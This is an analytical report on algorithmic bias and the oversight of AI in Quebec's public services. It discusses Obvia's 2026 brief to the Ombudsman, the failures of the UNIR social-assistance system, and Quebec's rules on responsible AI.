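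In an interview for Université Laval's *Qui prend la décision la plus équitable* (2025), Jacob's main message is that people too often focus on one stage and assume that removing the biases there is enough. The examples support this. Perfect crime records would not stop the police from extending SKALA to offences it can't predict, and a fair goal for the traffic lights would not help a pedestrian the cameras fail to detect. Jacob also warns organisations not to relax once the algorithm exists, because responsible use takes continuous work.

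The childcare-benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021 shows bias at several stages. The tax administration's algorithm rated immigrants as a higher fraud risk, but people had chosen to treat nationality as a sign of risk, and the authorities made parents repay whole benefits over small mistakes. Unbiased software would have spread those repayment demands more evenly, but they would still have been unjust.

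Canada's Chinook tool affects discretion without making any decision. Immigration officers use it to view information from many visa and permit applications at once, in a spreadsheet, and to draft their reasons. The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI and that officers decide every case. Immigration lawyers object that it makes it easier to refuse people quickly and with standard wording. In the 2024 grid, Chinook would probably belong with Ireland's speed cameras, as an automatic system that serves employees. Officers formally keep all their discretion, but how much they use depends on what the screen shows and how long they spend on each file. The degree of autonomy doesn't capture either of these factors.

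### Are algorithms more neutral than officials?

Many people defend AI in public services on the ground that it is neutral. France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, wrote in *Algorithmes* (2020) that, at first sight, software sorts files without human prejudice and applies the same criteria and weights to everyone, whatever their origin or sexual orientation. Brousseau writes that public bodies similarly expect decisions to be more impartial if fewer people take part in them. The argument has some merit, because two officials can treat the same file differently, and so can one official on two different days, whereas a fixed rule gives the same result each time.

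The Defender replies that people design the algorithms and that the data reflect human practices, so bias can enter at every stage. Jacob adds that the technology creates an illusion of precision and objectivity. The Dutch case shows why consistency isn't enough. An algorithm that treats every foreign applicant as a higher risk is consistent, and it affects far more people than one prejudiced official could.

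Brousseau calls the machine a mirror of society and concludes that studying algorithmic bias means above all studying human bias. This comparison fits historical bias but not every type of bias on the list, because a system can fail in a new setting even if nobody involved is prejudiced. The remedy in that case is better testing.

So the question has no general answer. A public body could answer it for one service by giving the same files to its officials and its software and comparing the results for different groups. Alpha's error rates did not come from such a comparison. Software is easier to test because a public body can rerun it on thousands of files after changing only the applicant's nationality, which it could hardly ask its officials to do. But the public body needs access to the system to do this, and Brousseau concedes that algorithmic systems are rather opaque.

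### Remedies, and who would use them

The book's last chapter matches particular problems with solutions meant to prevent, correct or remove biases. Obvia's 2026 report lists statistical software by Arthur Charpentier, of UQAM, that identifies, measures and reduces algorithmic bias. The book's argument implies that such tools can't be enough, since a system may pass a statistical test and still serve a badly chosen goal.

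Experts at the workshops on the 2024 cases also wanted public bodies to assess a system's impact before deployment and to keep evaluating it afterwards, including how staff use it. For ToxCast, they proposed an independent committee to carry out random inspections. These measures take time and expertise, and Jacob and Souissi had found that the bodies they studied struggled to keep their experts.

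Ombudsmen, who work outside the public body, need help too. Jacob says some told him they felt at a loss when citizens came to them after being harmed by an administrative decision made by AI. The Quebec Ombudsman wrote the book's preface and, according to Université Laval, recognised that its analytical grid and solutions were useful. Obvia cited the book in its 2026 brief to the Ombudsman.

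## How Obvia thinks government AI should be overseen

Obvia gave its fullest account of how to oversee AI in government in its July 2026 brief to the Quebec Ombudsman. Two of its advisers, Lyne Nantel and Esther Poisson, wrote the brief, and Loiseau reviewed it with Karine Gentelet, who directs Obvia's work with civil society. Jacob was not an author, but the brief quotes his book with Brousseau twice, once to question whether algorithms can show human judgement in complex social situations and once on how algorithms dilute the voice of minority groups.

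Obvia asks under what conditions public bodies can use AI legitimately, responsibly and democratically, rather than whether they should use it at all. Jacob starts from the same question in his reports.

### The case against judging AI by efficiency alone

Obvia argues that because people rely on public services for income, health care and schooling, a mistake or an obstacle can deprive them of something they have a right to. Some people have no computer or internet connection, some lack the skills, and some go online but benefit less than others. Obvia also points to a less familiar gap, in the data. A system that predicts future needs from the behaviour of current users has no data on people who don't use the service, so the service may keep developing without accounting for their needs.

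The Gouvernement du Québec (2024) said in a news release that it wants AI to make services better and more efficient, cut costs and improve citizens' experience. These aims can serve the same rights, because a family that waits two months for a benefit goes without it during that time, whoever processes the file.

Obvia also argues that software makes mistakes and can reproduce inequality, for instance when racial profiling by police has skewed its data. The official who should catch such errors may trust the software too much, a risk Obvia illustrates with Canada's Chinook tool. Obvia mentions that the government expects AI to make decisions more consistent, but it gives no figures comparing the software's errors with those of officials. The brief therefore shows that automation carries risks, but not that it makes services less fair than before.

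People also have trouble contesting decisions they can't see or understand. Those with weak digital skills often depend on relatives or community groups to deal with the administration, and have to share private information with them. An official who can explain a decision in person is a real alternative only if the public body can hire one, and staff shortages make that harder.

Obvia concludes that efficiency can't be the only test of a system. The government accepts this on paper, since efficiency belongs to just one of the twelve principles it sets for public bodies. The open question is what those bodies must do in practice. Obvia's recommendations fall into four groups:

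- **Inclusion:** Start from needs that people in the field have expressed, reach those who are less at ease online, and keep offline services that match the digital ones in accessibility, speed and quality.
- **Data protection:** Set clear limits on subcontracting, allow independent audits, assess privacy risks from the design stage, be very careful with foreign suppliers, and respect First Peoples' rights over their data.
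- **Public participation:** Explain what AI systems can and can't do, create permanent forums for discussion, and draw on citizens' knowledge when assessing projects.
- **Fairness and human control:** Train public servants, give people clear ways to contest and correct errors, and keep systems accountable throughout their lives.

The warning about foreign suppliers is based on the US Cloud Act, which lets the American government demand data from companies with ties to the United States, even if the data are stored in Quebec. Obvia points out that an American company, Epic Systems, supplies the software for Quebec's digital health records. The Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology promotes digital sovereignty but has awarded more than $400 million in contracts to Amazon Web Services.

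### Whether Quebecers trust the government with AI

In a 2025 survey that Obvia cites, nearly 45% of respondents did not favour the Quebec government's use of AI. Another survey asked 2,020 people about a government digital identity, which would let them prove who they are online. Of these, 12.3% were fully open to it, 64.7% were open on certain conditions, and 23.1% were not open at all. After the researchers proposed conditions in two rounds, almost 95% were open to it.

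Safeguards probably build support, but the jump to 95% overstates how much, because respondents were reacting to promises. In focus groups that Obvia also cites, people generally believed the government wanted to protect their data but doubted that it could, and a promise of better security doesn't resolve that doubt. The 95% figure is also about digital identity, not AI.

Some of the results also favour the government. Better security was the condition that persuaded the most people, but shorter waits came second. Respondents also wanted to reach every service from one place, although Obvia warns that centralising data makes it easier to profile people.

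The government has done little to find out more. In October 2024, it announced a public consultation on digital identity and AI, then cancelled it.

### UNIR and the end of the assigned agent

Obvia's main example is UNIR, a system for Quebec's social assistance files. The ministry of employment and social solidarity (MESS in French) built it to replace paper files and distribute the work across the province.

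A contractor scans the documents that recipients send in. The system puts the resulting tasks into a single pool for all of Quebec, ranks them by priority, and assigns them to agents according to their skills and availability. An agent in one region can therefore handle one step of a file from another region, and someone else may handle the next, so recipients no longer have an agent of their own.

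The reasons for this appear in internal documents that MESS (2026) released on 27 April in response to an access request. The ministry wanted wait times to be the same wherever recipients lived, and it had trouble recruiting agents in some regions. It also expected savings and hoped to keep jobs outside the big cities. The project cost $31.5 million, with recurring costs of about $3.5 million.

On 26 March 2026, *Enquête*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster Radio-Canada, reported on UNIR's failures. Obvia later held a webinar on the system at the request of community groups. Obvia describes delays, administrative errors, lost documents and recipients who have to explain their situation repeatedly to different agents.

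A week after the broadcast, the professional order of Quebec's social workers and family therapists (OTSTCFQ) wrote to the minister responsible, Chantal Rouleau. Its letter, *Préoccupations en lien avec le système informatique UNIR* (2026), warns that UNIR could in some cases interrupt services and distress already vulnerable people. The order asked for a rigorous review to measure the problem and, if necessary, changes so that people receive their benefits on time. Neither the order nor Obvia says how many people the failures affected.

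The ministry's own review of the project, from July 2025, makes the complaints more plausible:

- The ministry had planned a pilot but never ran a real one, because a tender that took 18 months and the Treasury Board's deadlines left too little time.
- Its description of the work processes was incomplete at the start, and several managers did not understand the finished system well.
- It postponed a change to the algorithm that would have matched tasks and agents better, and had still not made the change by July 2025.
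- It set up committees of managers and agents to advise on the project, but the review mentions no committee of recipients.

In June 2024, testing had also revealed that UNIR created a separate task for each application form, so one request for help could generate many tasks. The ministry had split its long form into several shorter ones during the pandemic, after designing the system. It planned to put a fix online that October and extended the project by two months to monitor the fix.

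None of this proves that UNIR caused the problems reported in the broadcast. In the same review, MESS maintained that the system ensures fair service for all clients, wherever they live. But MESS wrote the review eight months before *Enquête* aired, so it was defending the system's design rather than responding to the people who complained.

The access request also covered analyses of the risks to vulnerable clients. MESS identified one relevant document and withheld most of it, citing a legal exemption for commercial, financial and technical information. This supports Obvia's point about opacity better than anything in its brief, because even someone who knew what to ask for could not see how the ministry had assessed those risks.

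UNIR is a weaker example of algorithmic bias. Obvia goes from errors "committed by the algorithm" to the danger of biased training data, but presents no evidence that UNIR learned from such data or treats any group worse. Most of the harm seems to come from the decision to stop assigning agents, which the software made practical. The ministry could probably keep the electronic files and still give people with complicated cases a named agent. That would also make agents' discretion more useful, since it is hard to judge a stranger well from one task.

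### What Quebec already requires

Since February 2024, public bodies have had to tell the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology about every project or other initiative that uses AI. The rule was a response to a call for a public register from the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a government advisory body. Obvia counts 258 algorithms in the register, up from the 168 initiatives that Lawarée and Chanut cited in 2025, although some of the increase could come from better reporting. The entries include tools to prevent school dropout and to identify tax files that may break the rules.

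In December 2025, the minister replaced the ministry's main text on responsible AI use, a statement of principles from June 2024, with the version in Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025). Its twelve principles apply from a system's planning to its retirement, including when a supplier runs it. Public bodies remain fully responsible for what their systems do, and the effort they must make depends on the risks and expected benefits.

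Each principle comes with examples of how a public body can show that it complies. Some are demanding, such as testing before deployment how a system handles unexpected situations. Others are easy, such asLabelling AI use with a visual sign to meet the transparency principle, although the sign does not show people what the system did with their file.

The rules for generative AI are more detailed. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Guide d'application des mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) requires a risk analysis even when a system handles no personal information, and requires staff to be trained before they use it. Staff may not enter confidential information into public tools such as ChatGPT. The guide is less clear about human control. One table marks an emergency stop and human validation before critical actions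 as mandatory, but another passage lists both as recommendations.

By law, public bodies must also disclose fully automated decisions, explain them on request, and let the person affected put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

Together, these rules meet a good part of what Obvia asks for:

| Obvia's demand | What Quebec has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline services as good as digital ones | A principle against causing a digital divide | A standard for the speed and quality of offline service |
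| Privacy assessment from the design stage | A legal duty to assess projects that involve personal information | A general right for independent experts to audit systems |
| Caution with foreign suppliers | A preference for Quebec or Canadian suppliers where possible | Firm limits, and rules for First Peoples' data |
| Permanent public forums | A suggestion to involve affected groups in design | The forums |
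| Training for public servants | A principle of competence, and compulsory training for generative AI | Detailed requirements for other kinds of AI |
| Ways to contest errors | Explanations, and a review of fully automated decisions | The same review when software only influences the decision |

Most of these rules might not apply to UNIR. Agents still process the files, so the duty on fully automated decisions would not normally apply, and nothing suggests that the system uses generative AI. The statement of principles covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce a result, so it may not cover a program that only sorts tasks by fixed priorities.

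Obvia writes that many of its concerns apply to all automated processing, whether or not the software is strictly AI. Jacob's reports include simple automation for a similar reason. Extending the rules to all automated processing would probably help people on social assistance more than another principle about AI, because they suffer the same delay whichever technique causes it.

### Could anyone enforce the recommendations?

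A recommendation is enforceable only if an outsider can tell when a public body has ignored it. Obvia's demand for equal offline services comes closest to meeting this standard. An auditor could compare waiting times online, by telephone and at the counter, and the brief lists longer delays, extra costs and reduced availability as signs of a second-class service. It is also easy to check whether a public body has done a privacy assessment.

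Most of Obvia's other recommendations are too general for this. For example, two public bodies could sign the same contract with an American supplier and both say they had shown "great caution". Obvia wants clear ways to contest errors but does not say how quickly a public body should respond, who should hear the complaint, or whether benefits should continue in the meantime, which may matter most to someone on social assistance.

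The brief also sets no penalties and names no use of AI that the government should ban. The ministry goes further on bans, telling public bodies in its guide to identify uses of generative AI that they will prohibit or restrict. The government's statement of principles is also weak on enforcement, with no penalties or complaints procedure, and it leaves public bodies to show their own compliance.

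Obvia's recommendations are general, which lets the Ombudsman apply them to different services, and a brief does not need the detail of a bill. But the Ombudsman can only recommend changes. If its recommendations are as general as Obvia's, a ministry could accept all of them and change very little.

### From a framework law to public participation

Two years earlier, Obvia had backed a more binding approach. The directorate that Jacob led and Loiseau now leads produces "Dans l'œil de l'Obvia", a series of short briefings for public bodies. In March 2024, Obvia's *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* summarised *Prêt pour l'IA*, the report in which the Conseil de l'innovation had proposed the public register. Obvia had been a key participant in the consultation behind that report, and Jacob probably headed the directorate at the time.

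The Conseil also wanted a framework law on AI to give companies legal certainty and set broad directions for regulators in each sector. It argued that a law would give the rules a democratic character and help the public accept them. Obvia included the law among its key messages, but much of the briefing was about small companies that needed help with AI and how researchers could put public servants' fears into perspective.

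By December 2025, Obvia had shifted its emphasis to citizens. Its *Participation citoyenne et gouvernance inclusive de l'IA* (2025) criticised past government consultations as mostly one-off exercises that attracted people who already knew about AI, and said governments rarely reported back to participants. It proposed giving citizens seats on existing committees and publishing reports on what became of their advice. One of its models is Rennes, in France, where citizens chosen by lot have advised the city on digital policy since 2022.

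The briefing also quotes a participant in a workshop on Quebec's register. The participant discovered that AI was much more widespread than they had thought, did not understand its role in services, and concluded that there was no transparency. This is one person's reaction, but it shows that a public register can still leave people unsure how AI is used.

The July 2026 brief continues in this direction, and its recommendations no longer include a framework law. Obvia doesn't explain why. Participation might have improved UNIR, since recipients could have told the ministry how much they relied on their agents. But participation works better alongside a framework law, because a forum can't make a ministry listen, and a law could give people a right to a named contact or a deadline for correcting mistakes.

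Quebec is also taking part in an international review of how ready it is to use AI responsibly. The review uses a method designed by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. Quebec's international relations ministry chose Obvia and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a professor at the Université de Montréal, to guide it. According to Obvia's *Faire le point sur l'intégration responsable de l'IA au Québec* (2026), the review began on 27 February 2026, and UNESCO was to publish the final report that autumn.

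The researchers must answer more than 120 questions, on subjects from data policy to health, and will consult people in government, industry, universities and civil society. UNESCO gives no scores or rankings, so the report's value will depend on how plainly it describes the gaps in Quebec's rules. The 17-member steering committee includes officials from three ministries, among them the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology, but nobody from an organisation that represents people on social assistance.
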